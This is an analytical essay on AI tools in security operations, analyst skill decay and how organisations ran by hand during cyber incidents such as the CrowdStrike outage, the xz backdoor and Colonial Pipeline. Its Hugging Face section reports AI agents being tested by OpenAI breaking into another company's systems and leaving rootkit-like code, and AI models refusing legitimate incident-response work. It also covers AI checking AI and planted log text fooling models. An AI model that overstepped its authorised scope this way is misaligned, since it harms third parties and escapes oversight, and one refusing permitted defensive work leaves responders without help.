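*A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues, 2026) describes six months of work with the security team of a multinational company. The study had 18 participants, including managers and members of neighbouring teams. Researchers and analysts built tools together to write log searches, find machines that had stopped reporting, and draft explanations of how incidents happened. The analysts treated the tools' output as provisional and checked whether it made sense and was consistent across similar cases.

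In the interviews, a new recruit who regularly began investigations with the tool that drafts explanations thought it could help train other newcomers. The recruit also said it had helped them catch up faster after a month away from work. Another analyst said the tools helped the team learn more. These comments suggest that AI could help people learn skills or refresh them after a break. But a recruit who always starts from the tool's explanation gets little practice at deciding where to start, and the study did not test anyone without the tools.

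The tools also depended on the analysts' own knowledge. The first version of the search tool relied almost entirely on a supplier's published examples, and analysts found its results poor. They used it more after they contributed examples from their own investigations and the researchers made it easier to supply log data. A SOC that loses its experienced people may therefore lose the source of such examples while its network and the attacks on it are changing.

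### What practitioners tell each other

Nath, Huang and colleagues (2026) covered a wider range of workplaces in *Like a Hammer, It Can Build, It Can Break*, analysing 892 posts written between December 2022 and September 2025 on three Reddit cybersecurity forums. The posters' jobs are unverified, and people who discuss AI online are probably more interested in it than their colleagues are.

Posters most often discussed using AI to sort alerts and respond to incidents. However, only 18% of posts about AI that had already been adopted concerned this work, compared with 28% for writing scripts and searches and 26% for reports. Five posts described AI that completed routine tasks by itself. In one, a security chief described a system that can isolate machines and disable accounts without human approval.

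Posters disagreed about whether checking the AI uses up the time it saves. One senior analyst reported that sorting an alert took less than two minutes, down from about 45. Another poster reported that their team spent almost four times as much effort correcting the AI as dealing with incidents. Many posters wanted a person to verify the results. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in SOC Operations* (Boughton and Reid, 2025), a separate survey of 58 professionals, found that only 19% reported high trust in AI recommendations.

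Nath and colleagues point to a "circular dependency" in plans to turn analysts into supervisors of AI, because supervisors would need experience that entry-level work used to provide. This is Bainbridge's concern about later generations, applied to SOCs. It is an inference from what posters expect to happen, and the study did not compare analysts trained before and after the change.

### The missing test without the AI

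None of these studies measured how well analysts worked without AI both before they started using it and after months of relying on it. The closest is a small test of an earlier version of the Companion. In *Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps*, Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou (2026) worked each of eight real tickets both by hand and with the AI, and report that the AI reduced the time by about 40%.

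The order made a large difference, because whoever worked a ticket the second time already knew the case. The AI-assisted attempt took 56% less time than the manual one when it came second, but only 4% less when it came first. First attempts averaged 15.9 minutes by hand and 10.0 minutes with the AI, which suggests a real saving, though these were different tickets. The participants had built the tool and knew the manual procedure, so the test does not show what happens to analysts who come to depend on AI.

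The eSentire findings also provide little evidence about agents that act alone. Most of the evidence that analysts keep control comes from tools that could not take control themselves. An analyst with a chat assistant still has to find the evidence, choose what to ask and put the answers together. The Companion does most of that and gives the analyst a finished report to judge. If an agent closes the alert itself, the analyst may never see the case, and so gets no practice and no chance to notice a mistake.

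### Trials with and without AI

Two trials compared people who had AI help with people who did not. In one, the Cloud Security Alliance's *Beyond the Hype* (2025), analysts who investigated simulated alerts with an AI tool from Dropzone AI were 45–61% faster and 22–29% more accurate than those without it. Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes Beyond the Hype* (2025) reports that the organisers randomly assigned the 148 participants to the AI or to conventional tools, so differences in ability are unlikely to explain the results. Dropzone AI, which sells the tool, helped produce the study. Help Net Security's *Your SOC is tired, AI isn't* adds that people working manually tended to slow down and record less detail as the exercise went on.

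In an earlier Microsoft trial, which Ndichu and colleagues summarise, 149 novices worked 25.9% faster and 7% more accurately with the company's own security assistant. Both trials support using AI while it works. Neither trial tested people who had grown used to AI and then lost it, so the results for the groups without AI may overestimate how well such people would do after a failure.

Teams of analysts and AI also appear to do better than AI alone at some tasks. Kramer and colleagues, cited by Banstola, Irving and colleagues, studied summaries of 50 real incidents with 18 analysts. The AI's own summaries often left out critical details or contained errors, while analysts working with it produced clearer summaries with less effort.

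### AI agents on familiar attacks

AI can be very accurate at sorting alerts about known attacks. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), GPT-5 classified 98% of alerts correctly on one public dataset and 97.1% on another. But the second dataset contained only five real attacks among 35 alerts, and GPT-5 missed one of them, so a tool can have high overall accuracy and still miss a fifth of the attacks. Threat research, in which analysts study attackers and their methods, seems harder to automate. *CyberThreat-Eval* (2026) found that AI reduced analysts' workload but struggled to reach expert level at tasks such as identifying attackers' techniques.

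An agent also needs to stop investigating at the right point. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested five common ways of organising an agent's reasoning, all with the same underlying model. The agents investigated 1,247 alerts from a recorded four-day attack scenario and could search the logs for evidence. The five approaches missed between 40.4% and 70.2% of the 225 attack alerts.

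The agents often treated an empty search result as evidence that nothing was wrong. When their searches found no records, four of the five approaches dismissed at least 88% of the attack alerts. Agents would be prone to the same mistake with the water company's remote-access appliance, which keeps no useful records. Asking an agent to review its own work introduced more errors than it fixed. One form of self-review corrected 16 decisions but made 79 correct ones wrong, and another corrected 25 but made 132 wrong.

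Tsegai and colleagues then built a system in which one agent proposes a decision, a second challenges it from a separate context, and a third decides between them. The third agent needs stronger evidence to close an alert than to pass it to a person. The system missed only 3.1% of the attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts. The third agent corrected 31 proposed decisions and overturned no correct ones.

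This is the strongest evidence that a second AI can catch a first one's mistakes, but the attacks in the test were very similar. Of the 225 attack alerts, 220 came from two detection rules that never fired on harmless activity in the sample. Passing on every alert from those two rules would have caught 97.8% of the attack alerts with no false alarms, although nobody could have known that without being told which alerts were attacks. Only two alerts concerned an intruder gaining higher privileges on a machine, and missing both would have added less than one percentage point to the overall miss rate. The researchers also designed the new system after studying failures on the same alerts, so it may do less well on others.

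### AI agents after a break-in

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SecRespond*, tested how well AI agents handle a later stage of the work, when they must work out what happened in an attack and write a plan to remove the intruder. They attacked ten cloud servers through known flaws, weak settings and similar routes, then gave the agents a copy of each server's disk and the alerts and scan results from a security product. Three AI models graded the agents' reports against 280 checkpoints written by security experts.

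The best of 23 models, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 72.4%, and no model found and fixed everything on any server. The agents were good at explaining problems that an alert had exposed, but weaker at finding intrusions that had raised no alert. On average they met 75.4% of the checkpoints for identifying the intrusion, but only 58.8% of those for finding how the attacker could return. Their repair plans were worse still, and an organisation that followed one might restore service but leave the attacker a way back in.

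AI companies have released stronger models since that test in July 2026, and these would probably score higher. Wang and colleagues did not give the same servers to people, so it is unknown whether an average incident responder would score above or below 72.4% in the same time.

These benchmarks used recorded attacks, public datasets or known weaknesses, and none used a zero-day exploit. In most of them, the agent started from an alert that another program had raised. Some later steps of an attack would look much the same after a zero-day break-in, so the results are relevant to finding backdoors and stolen accounts, but they do not measure how often an AI or a person would notice an entirely new way in.

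### Whether a second AI would be a better fallback

Anyone who proposes keeping people in reserve has to explain why a second AI would not do the job better. The AI would always be on duty, while a responder called at home at night might need an hour to act. It could read thousands of alerts without getting tired, and it would not lose skill while waiting. The company could also test it every day, which incident responders would not accept.

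As in Gan and Gan's model, however, a second tool can replace people only if it is independent of the first. Suppose a share *u* of new attacks leaves no trace in the records that both tools read, and the tools miss shares *m*₁ and *m*₂ of the remaining attacks, independently of each other. The share that both miss is then

*u* + (1 − *u*) × *m*₁ × *m*₂

If *u* is 10% and each tool misses a ninth of the attacks it could have seen, each tool misses 20% of all attacks. If all their failures were independent, only 4% of attacks would get past both. With the shared gap, about 11% get past both, even if their other failures are independent. Adding more tools of the same kind could never bring that figure below 10%.

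Shared records are only one reason two tools may fail together. They may run on the same supplier's model, so that one outage stops both. An attacker who plants misleading text in a log may fool every model that reads it. The tools may also have been trained on the same past attacks and so miss the same new one.

Organisations can avoid some of this dependence. Tsegai and colleagues set agents against each other, and separating the agents' contexts greatly reduced errors on familiar attacks even though they used the same model. The university's Companion ran on a computer inside the SOC, and the three-way checking system also worked well with a small model whose weights anyone can download. An organisation could therefore run a second AI on its own hardware, using a different developer's model, and depend much less on one supplier, though it would still have to give that AI different evidence.

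People who take over from the AI have the same weakness if they read the same logs or start from the AI's summary. They are most useful when they bring in new information. On 12 tickets, the university's analysts did this by supplying details that the Companion's searches had not found. At the water company, someone could phone the employee whose account is in use, or copy the appliance's storage and examine it. An AI could help examine the copy, but someone must first suspect the appliance and get access to it.

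The results support using a separate AI as the first fallback for sorting alerts about familiar attacks, particularly at night and in the first minutes. No trial has compared people with a second AI on zero-day attacks, so the results do not justify giving up human investigators for those. None of these tests required an AI to disconnect a plant's controls or keep its service running.

A second AI could be especially useful before anyone knows the first has failed. It could recheck some of the alerts the first has closed and send those where its verdict differs to an analyst. The university's analysts accepted all 38 of the Companion's benign verdicts, so a SOC could start by rechecking verdicts of that kind.

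## Incidents in which automated defences missed the attack or failed

Participants in benchmarks and trials know that the attacks are staged. Incident reports describe people who were not expecting an incident. The reports also cover work that the trials leave out, such as repairing thousands of machines or replacing stolen passwords. But the victim or the supplier usually writes the report, and neither has much reason to dwell on its own mistakes.

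### The faulty CrowdStrike update of July 2024

Many large organisations run Falcon, CrowdStrike's EDR program, on their Windows machines. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent those machines new Falcon settings, which caused a worldwide outage with no attacker involved. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the update was supposed to gather data on possible new attack techniques.

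The component that checked updates before release and the component that read them on customers' machines were designed for different inputs. According to SecurityWeek's summary of CrowdStrike's findings, the second component then tried to read memory outside its permitted range, and the company had no test for this case. Falcon runs in the innermost part of Windows, so the error crashed the whole machine. When the machine restarted, it loaded the same file and crashed again. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines.

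This failure was obvious, but repairing it was slow. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then millions of machines were in what TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* calls "reboot loops", and most could not stay on long enough to receive the correction. GeekWire explains that someone had to start each machine in safe mode, a reduced version of Windows, and delete the faulty file. TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage* describes this repair as almost too simple, but staff had to repeat it on every computer unless an administrator found a way to automate it. Disk encryption slowed them further, because Windows requires a long recovery key before starting an encrypted machine in safe mode.

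If each repair takes ten minutes, a technician can repair 48 machines in an eight-hour shift, so a company with 5,000 crashed machines would need about 104 shifts. Twenty technicians would finish in just over five days if they could reach every machine and had all the keys.

Recovery times varied widely. CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024) credits customers and partners with bringing many systems back within hours. CRN's *Microsoft* reports that major airlines were making progress by Saturday, while TechTarget found that disruption continued into the following week. Delta Air Lines told investors that it had cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, and its main competitors recovered sooner. Delta's service did not resume as soon as its computers restarted, partly because its crew-assignment software could not catch up with all the changes.

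By 29 July, the number of Windows machines reporting to CrowdStrike was back to about 99% of its level before the update, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024). The number normally varies by about 1% from week to week, so the remaining damage could no longer be distinguished from ordinary variation. But the figure combines all customers, including those whose machines were switched off that morning and never crashed, so it does not show how long the slowest organisations took to recover.

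The fix for the CrowdStrike fault was to delete a file, which takes almost no skill, but organisations lacked people on site, administrator rights and recovery keys. CrowdStrike diagnosed the fault and told every customer what to do, so the incident gives little evidence about whether customers' own staff could have worked out the fix. In a zero-day attack, the supplier may have no instructions for several days.

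### The xz backdoor of March 2024

xz is a free compression program included in most versions of Linux. Someone who had spent more than two years gaining the trust of the project's maintainer hid a backdoor in it, which could give an attacker access through SSH, the program administrators use to log in to servers remotely. Hackaday's *Security Alert* (2024) reports that the releases of late February and 9 March 2024 both contained the malicious code, most of it disguised as test files. Part of the code was only in the packaged releases, so people who looked at the project's public repository would have seen nothing wrong. Scanners that rely on signatures had no pattern to match.

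Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the PostgreSQL database, found the backdoor while investigating a performance problem. *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024) describes odd symptoms over several weeks on a test version of Debian, a Linux distribution. SSH logins were using a lot of processing power, and a failed login took about 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. Freund traced the extra processing to the xz library. At first he thought someone had tampered with Debian's copy, but he found the same code in the original project. He published his findings on 29 March, about five weeks after the first malicious release.

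Valgrind, an automated tool that checks software for memory errors, had reported problems after the xz update. It did not flag them as signs of an attack, and the second malicious release included changes to stop the errors. A person had to connect the memory errors with the slow logins.

Freund later wrote on social media that the discovery had required many coincidences. He was using a test version of Debian and measuring database performance, so a half-second delay mattered to him. He also remembered the Valgrind errors from weeks earlier. According to Linux Compatible, most of the affected distributions were either very new or updated continuously, so the backdoor had not yet reached most servers. If it had gone unnoticed for another year, it could have reached many of them.

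It was lucky that Freund found the backdoor, and that he found it so early, but the chance that someone would eventually find it may not have been small. Suppose each person who uses an affected system has a one in a thousand chance of noticing something odd and tracing it to its source. If they act independently, the chance that at least one of *n* people does so is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is 63% for 1,000 people and above 99.9% for 10,000. Nobody knows the true numbers, but widely used open software gives many strangers a chance to notice a problem.

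A company defending its own network has far fewer such chances. In the same calculation, a team of ten would find the backdoor about 1% of the time. The team may also be unable to look inside a product that its manufacturer keeps closed, as with the water company's remote-access appliance.

Freund needed more than luck to trace a slow login to a backdoor. He knew how to measure where a program spends its time, and he kept investigating after the first plausible explanation. Xygeni's *XZ Backdoor Attack* points out that he was not a security analyst, and compares him with a user who warned the software company Codecov in 2021 that one of its scripts did not match its published checksum, a number that changes if someone alters the file. Both noticed something that was not an alert, so an analyst who sees only the alert queue would have had no reason to start looking.

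Diagnosing the problem took scarce skill, but once Freund knew the cause, others could help. In a follow-up message on the same mailing list, he thanked the many people who had contributed, and the group was still finding new details when he published. Distributions such as Debian, Fedora and Arch issued advisories, and the repair was easy for most administrators, who only had to install a safe version.

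### The SharePoint attacks of July 2025

Many organisations run SharePoint, Microsoft's software for storing and sharing documents, on their own servers. In May 2025, a researcher showed at a hacking contest in Berlin that an outsider could combine two flaws to take over such a server. Microsoft's fixes, released on 8 July, were incomplete, and attackers found a way around them. The new flaw, CVE-2025-53770, was a zero-day, so even servers with every available update were vulnerable.

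Automated detection worked in at least one place. Eye Security, a Dutch company that monitors other companies' networks, reported that on the evening of 18 July an EDR program flagged a suspicious file on a customer's server. The file looked like an ordinary web shell, and an analyst could have removed it and closed the case. The company's staff examined it further and found that it gave the attacker the server's cryptographic keys. The web logs also showed that the attacker had reached the server without logging in, so a stolen password could not explain the break-in.

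The staff concluded that the flaw was new. They scanned more than 8,000 SharePoint servers on the internet and found dozens that attackers had already broken into. The company later raised its count to more than 400 systems. EDR had detected what the attacker did after entry, and people worked out what the alert meant. However, the campaign had begun before the alert. Microsoft later found that attackers had been trying to exploit the original two flaws since at least 7 July.

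Microsoft warned its customers on 19 July and released complete fixes for two versions of SharePoint on 20 July and for a third on 21 July. In the meantime, it advised customers to turn on a feature that let antivirus software inspect requests to the server, or to disconnect the server from the internet if they could not. Companies that had to disconnect needed someone with the authority to take their documents offline to be available that weekend.

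The fix left the most important work to administrators. SharePoint uses its keys to sign data that it sends to a user's browser and later receives back. An attacker with the keys can sign malicious data, which the server will accept and run. Installing the fix does not change the keys, so administrators also had to replace them, restart the web service on every SharePoint server and look for signs of an earlier intrusion.

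An organisation that installed the update and did nothing more could have remained open to attack for months, while its records would have listed the server as fully patched. Preventing this depended on an administrator who understood why the keys mattered, or who at least read Microsoft's instructions to the end. Searching for an earlier intrusion was harder because it required someone who could read web logs and knew what normal requests looked like.

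### The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the internal systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. The attack lasted from 9 to 13 July, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026).

The first alarm came from AI. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that a language model sorts the company's security records to separate real signals from daily noise, and that a combination of such signals revealed the break-in. Each signal was weak on its own. SANS, a security training organisation, published an account by a co-author of a post-mortem that Hugging Face's team had reviewed. According to this account, the early probes each fell below the threshold for escalation.

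The AI detected the attack late. Hugging Face wrote on Thursday 16 July that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week", which suggests that detection came about four days after the attack began. Red Sky Alliance's *Rebuilding Hugging Face* describes two days of reconnaissance, a quiet day and then a day of intense activity. The agents also spread through several groups of servers over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day. This suggests that it was previously too slow to call people at weekends, though the company does not say how long any alarm waited.

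Staff then closed the flaws that the agents had used, removed their access and replaced the stolen passwords and keys. They also began replacing others as a precaution. It was harder to decide which servers they could still trust, because the agents had scattered code from a hacking exercise across them that looked very much like rootkits, programs that hide an intruder's presence. Where staff could not tell whether the code was a real rootkit, they rebuilt the system from a clean copy. They rebuilt about a third of the company's infrastructure this way.

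Staff could rebuild without working out when the attack began, because the clean copies did not depend on that date. Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) lists "immutable infrastructure", meaning servers that staff replace instead of repairing, among the measures that worked. Many organisations could not do the same. For example, a water company's pump controllers may have settings that engineers have adjusted on site for years and never saved anywhere else.

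AI contributed most to the investigation, although the first attempt failed. The responders gave the attack records to Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, which refused much of the work because their safety measures could not distinguish people investigating an attack from people planning one. The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai that they could run on their own computers. They used it to reconstruct the timeline, decode the attackers' commands and list the stolen credentials. Hugging Face estimates that this took hours instead of the usual days.

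The amount of material makes that estimate plausible. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* reports 17,600 attacker actions in 6,280 groups, and quotes Hugging Face as saying that reconstructing them by hand was "impractical". At one minute per action, a person would need 293 hours to read them all. Reading one action from each group would still take about 105 hours, or nearly three working weeks.

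When the first AI refused, the team turned to another AI. This supports the case for keeping a second model on an organisation's own hardware, but it does not show how well the responders could have investigated without any AI. The refusal also made the failure obvious. If the model had accepted the records and left out half of the stolen passwords, the team might not have looked for a replacement.

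Hugging Face was also unusually well prepared for this problem because running AI models is its business. Few security teams could set up a large open model during an incident, so the writer at SANS advises them to test one beforehand.

The agents made some of the defenders' work easier by repeating steps that had already succeeded, filling logs with incoherent text and leaving behind the keys to files they had encrypted. A careful human spy would probably produce fewer signals for an AI to combine, so the detection of these agents within four days is not a good guide to how quickly defenders would detect an attacker who is trying to stay hidden.

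### Two security teams under the same attack

None of these incidents shows how another team would have handled the same attack, but a test by CISA comes closer. CISA's red team, a group that attacks organisations with their consent, used the same methods at the same time against a government services body and a water and wastewater operator. CISA published the results in August 2026, and IntelFusions' *One SOC caught CISA's red team in 2 minutes. One never did* (2026) describes them.

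One security operations centre caught the first malicious program and disconnected the affected machines in 10, 2 and 20 minutes. These times are close to the 5 and 15 minutes assumed earlier for an analyst on duty, which suggests people can act within the first half-hour if they notice the attack. At the other organisation, nobody responded. Its defence tools had raised alerts, but these were lost among thousands of false alarms. The red team eventually read the security team's email to find out whether anyone had noticed the attack.

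Both teams had alerts, so the difference between them was largely in how people responded. The red team still took over the entire Windows domain, which controls user accounts, at both organisations and reached the systems each had named as most sensitive. Quickly isolating a few machines does not lock out an intruder who controls other machines or has valid credentials.

The test did not depend on a zero-day exploit. At the government services body, for example, the red team got in through default passwords and took control through badly configured certificates, which computers use to prove who a user is. A defending team that misses such an attack has little reason to expect to notice the same activity after a zero-day break-in. Two organisations are too few to show how common either response is, and they differed in their networks as well as their staff.

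### Attacks that leave no report

Published incidents cannot show how often automated defences fail, because attacks that are blocked usually go unreported. A product that stops 999 attacks out of 1,000 becomes known for the one it missed. A collection of incidents will therefore make automated defences look less reliable than they are.

Undetected attacks, by contrast, make people look better at finding attacks than they are. Suppose 100 attacks get past the software. In one case, staff discover 60, outsiders such as the police report 20, and 20 remain hidden. In another, staff discover six, outsiders report two, and 92 remain hidden. If victims publish every attack they know about, readers will see in both cases that staff discovered 75%, but the true shares are 60% and 6%. Google Cloud's figure for how often organisations find the first evidence themselves also leaves out undetected attacks.

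The xz backdoor is publicly known because Freund found it. If he and everyone else had missed it, no account of failed defences would include it. Nobody can tell from the published cases how many similar backdoors are still in use.

Victims and the companies that help them also decide what to publish. CrowdStrike had customers to reassure, Eye Security sells the kind of monitoring that found the SharePoint attacks, and Hugging Face's business depends on open models like the one it praised. Their technical findings may be entirely accurate, but they had less reason to mention an ignored alert or an expert they could not find.

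The reports also seldom mention how many responders were available, how much experience they had or when they had last worked without their usual tools. Without these details, readers cannot tell whether a quick recovery was due to skill, good preparation or an easy attack.

Red-team tests avoid part of this problem because the attackers record every step and can count what the defenders missed. But the organisations that agree to a test may be unusual. Some volunteer because they are confident and others because they already suspect a weakness, so even a large set of tests might not represent organisations that never ask for one.

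## Incidents in which organisations ran by hand

CrowdStrike's customers and the responders at Hugging Face had to repair computers. When an attack disables the computers that a pipeline, power grid or hospital relies on, plant operators, field crews and nurses also have to keep the service going without those computers. Several organisations have done this, some for a few hours and others for weeks.

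As far as is publicly known, most of these attacks did not use a zero-day exploit, and nobody has reported that any of them defeated an AI. In the older cases the intruders got in through infected emails, stolen passwords or a forgotten account. The cases are still evidence about manual operation, because operators who lose their computers have much the same work to do whatever the cause. The cause matters more during recovery, because a company that does not know how the intruder got in cannot easily tell when it is safe to switch the computers back on. A zero-day exploit would probably make that wait longer.

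### Colonial Pipeline, May 2021

Colonial Pipeline moves petrol, diesel and jet fuel from refineries on the American Gulf Coast to New York Harbor through more than 5,500 miles of pipeline. It normally carries over 100 million gallons a day, about 45% of the fuel used on the East Coast. *Testimony of Joseph Blount* (Blount, 2021), the chief executive's prepared statement to a Senate committee, gives the company's timeline of the attack.

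Just before five in the morning on Friday 7 May, an employee found a ransom note on a computer in the office network. The employee told the supervisor in the control centre, who ordered a halt. The supervisor didn't need an executive's permission, because Colonial lets every employee stop work if they think safety is at risk. Even so, staff didn't begin closing the pipeline until about 5:55, almost an hour after the employee found the note. By 6:10 they had confirmed that all of it was shut.

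The attackers had encrypted office systems, and by the time of the hearing in June investigators had found no sign that the attackers had reached the OT. The staff could not know that on the morning of the attack, and Blount told the senators that even a one per cent chance of an intruder in the control system justified the shutdown. The shutdown protected the pumps and valves, but it was not isolation because it also stopped the fuel.

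For the next few days, employees collected readings along the pipeline by hand and reported them as they went, because the control system could not show the data. They also drove more than 29,000 miles to inspect the 5,500-mile pipeline because, as Blount explained in Senator James Lankford's *Lankford Questions Colonial Pipeline CEO Following Ransomware Cyber Attack*, the company could not at first rule out a physical attack. At an average of 30 miles an hour, the driving alone would take about 970 hours, or some 120 eight-hour shifts. Colonial had about 950 employees.

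According to Blount's statement, Colonial returned some local lines to manual operation "within hours", with help from the incident-response firm Mandiant. The company's public updates from that week suggest a slower start. On 9 May, two days after the attack, it first announced that some smaller lines were working. On 10 May it added that one main line, between North Carolina and Maryland, was running under manual control while existing fuel stocks lasted. The general restart began on the evening of 12 May, about five and a half days after the shutdown. Part of that time was spent scanning systems for malware before reconnecting them.

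Senator Josh Hawley asked Blount whether the company could run the pipeline by hand in a future attack. The U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 117-429* records his reply that Colonial had run small portions manually to ease the shortage. Its operations team had discussed running the whole system that way, but concluded that repairing the essential office systems would be quicker. Blount said of the people who used to run such infrastructure manually that "they are retiring or they are gone". Colonial still had the last of that generation, and Blount said they had made possible what the company managed to do.

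This is close to Bainbridge's concern about plants that rely on their veterans, but the evidence is a few sentences from one witness. Blount did not mention the retirements in the prepared statement, and did not say how many veterans there were or what they did that younger colleagues could not. In the exchange with Lankford, Blount instead attributed the speed of the recovery to 57 years of training employees to respond to any kind of threat.

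Colonial's regulator, the Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA), had already inspected the company's control-room procedures between January and November 2020. Pipeline & Gas Journal's *PHMSA Issues Proposed Civil Penalty to Colonial Pipeline Company* reports that the agency told the company soon afterwards that it had probably broken several rules, one of them by failing to plan and prepare adequately for a manual shutdown and restart. After the attack, PHMSA proposed penalties of $986,400 and alleged that these failures had contributed to the national disruption. The allegation applies mostly to the restart, since the shutdown went quickly.

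Blount's explanation and PHMSA's allegation call for different remedies. If Colonial lacked people who knew manual operation, it needed to train some before the last veterans left. If it lacked a plan, it might have had enough capable people who did not know which lines to start first or who should stand at which valve. Both may be true, and neither the hearing nor the allegation establishes how much each problem contributed.

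### The decision to pay

Colonial decided to negotiate with the attackers on the evening of 7 May and paid them 75 bitcoins, worth about $4.4 million, the next day. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *Senators query Colonial Pipeline CEO about cyberattack shutdown* (2021), executives chose to pay rather than operate manually because they decided it would be faster to pay and restart the computers.

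The hearing record connects the payment and manual operation only loosely. Blount said the company paid in order to have every possible tool for a quick restart. Blount compared manual operation with repairing the office systems, but did not say on which day the operations team discussed it. A company that could have run most of its pipeline by hand would presumably have felt less pressure to pay on the second day, but nobody asked Blount whether that was so.

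Paying the ransom did not bring a quick recovery either. Blount said the attackers' decryption tool worked, but imperfectly, and a month after the attack Colonial was only just bringing seven finance systems back. By Hawley's count, nearly 16,000 petrol stations had run out of fuel, partly because drivers rushed to fill their tanks. At normal volumes the pipeline would have carried about 550 million gallons during the shutdown. Blount did not say how much the manually operated lines delivered, so the share of output that Colonial kept is unknown, though clearly small.

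### The Ukrainian grid, December 2015

On 23 December 2015, intruders took over the control computers of three Ukrainian electricity distributors and opened circuit breakers at dozens of substations, cutting power to about 225,000 customers. They had got in months earlier through infected email attachments and then used stolen passwords. At one company, operators watched the cursor move across their screen as the intruders switched off the supply. SANS and E-ISAC, the American electricity industry's centre for sharing threat information, published a joint analysis in March 2016.

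The distributors sent crews to the substations to switch the equipment to local control and close the breakers by hand. Power returned everywhere within about one to six hours. Restoring remote control took far longer, because the intruders had overwritten the software in the devices that connect the substations to the control centres. *Wired* reported that workers were still operating some breakers by hand more than two months later.

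The crews therefore kept almost all of the service running, but somebody had to be available to work the breakers until engineers replaced the damaged devices. Public accounts do not include the number of people involved. As a rough guide, staffing one post around the clock takes 21 eight-hour shifts a week, or just over four full-time workers. One of the three distributors had lost 30 substations, and keeping one person at each would have taken about 126 people, plus cover for sickness and holidays. A distributor could manage with fewer if crews travelled between sites, but they would respond more slowly to the next fault.

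The crews probably learned to operate breakers by hand through ordinary field work, since crews switch them locally during maintenance and after storms. After the attack, they had to do this familiar job at many places at once. The equipment also still had working manual controls. *Wired* pointed out that many American grid systems lack such a backup, so a crew with the same skills could not operate them by hand.

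### Norsk Hydro, March 2019

Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium producer, had about 35,000 employees in 40 countries when ransomware spread through its network on 19 March 2019. The attackers had got in through an infected attachment in an email that appeared to come from a customer. Hydro refused to pay and rebuilt its systems from backups, which took months.

The output figures the company published during the recovery varied widely between plants, although the plants had lost the same network. Its smelters, alumina refineries and power stations produced almost normally with more manual work. The division that presses aluminium into profiles for car parts and other products ran at about half its usual rate in the first days and at 70 to 80% after a week. One unit of that division, which makes building systems such as façades and window frames, was still almost at a standstill.

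A likely reason is that workers in some plants need more information about each job than workers in others. A smelter produces much the same metal all day, but a profile plant works to order. A worker who can run the press by hand still has to know which shape to press, how long to cut it and where to send it, and those details were on the encrypted computers. This would explain why skill with the machines helped less in some plants than in others, but Hydro did not test it, and the plants also differed in equipment and staff.

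The BBC reported in June 2019 that retired workers had returned to some Hydro plants to help run the lines the old way, while the whole workforce used pen and paper. Hydro could get this help because the retirees still lived nearby and were willing to return. The company did not publish how many came back or how much of the output depended on them. It estimated that the first week cost 300 to 350 million Norwegian kroner, mostly from lost production in the profile division.

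### A hospital on paper

The University of Vermont Medical Center lost access to its electronic patient records for about 28 days after a ransomware attack in October 2020. Doctors and nurses wrote orders and notes on paper, and staff carried results between departments. According to the *New York Times*, the cancer centre could at first treat only about one in four of its usual chemotherapy patients. Staff there tried to reconstruct complicated treatment plans from memory, since a safe dose depends on what the patient has already received.

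The hospital had moved to electronic records about eleven years earlier, so many younger staff had probably never cared for patients using paper charts, and some older colleagues were out of practice. *Anatomy of a Cyberattack*, a series of articles by pathologists at the hospital, describes 25 days of laboratory work without the usual systems and the teaching of junior doctors during the disruption. The figure for chemotherapy does not separate the effect of inexperience from that of missing information. Even an expert in paper charts would have struggled without knowing a patient's last dose.

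Hannah Neprash, Claire McGlave and Sayeh Nikpay measured how ransomware attacks affected patients across many American hospitals, using the records of Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older people. The number of patients treated fell by 17 to 25% in the first week of an attack. Among patients already in hospital when it began, deaths rose from about three in 100 to about four in 100. The study covers the whole disruption, including delayed tests and patients sent elsewhere, so it doesn't show how many of the extra deaths, if any, happened because staff were unpractised at working by hand.

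Sending patients elsewhere is itself a fallback, but it relies on other hospitals having working computers and adds to their workload. Christian Dameff and colleagues examined two emergency departments in San Diego near a hospital group that lost its systems for a month in 2021. Ambulance arrivals at the two departments rose from 1,741 in the four weeks before the attack to 2,354 in the four weeks after it began, and the median wait rose from 21 minutes to 31.

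### The water and power attacks of July 2026

Between 26 and 31 July 2026, attackers interfered with internet-connected controllers at water and wastewater utilities in at least seven American states. *Alpena Township, Michigan, restores water and sewer monitoring after cyberattack* (DysruptionHub, 2026) links 13 incidents to the campaign, while *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days* (Zorz, 2026) mentions a coordinated attack on more than 30 community water utilities. Some of the difference between these counts may arise because one incident at a shared supplier can affect many utilities.

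American officials warned in August that hackers were using an AI-generated script against a device that had played a key role in the water attacks (Axios, *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities*, 2026). The FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency found that the attackers had changed the controllers' network addresses and passwords, after which operators could no longer monitor or control them.

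Alpena Township, which has about 9,100 residents, kept its water and sewer services running after 27 July, when it lost the supplier's cloud platform it used to monitor wells, pumps, tanks and sewer stations remotely. F&V, the contractor that runs the water and sewer systems, reprogrammed controllers at several sites to restore the connection and had finished by late August. According to F&V, other customers of the same supplier had more trouble because their networks also controlled water treatment.

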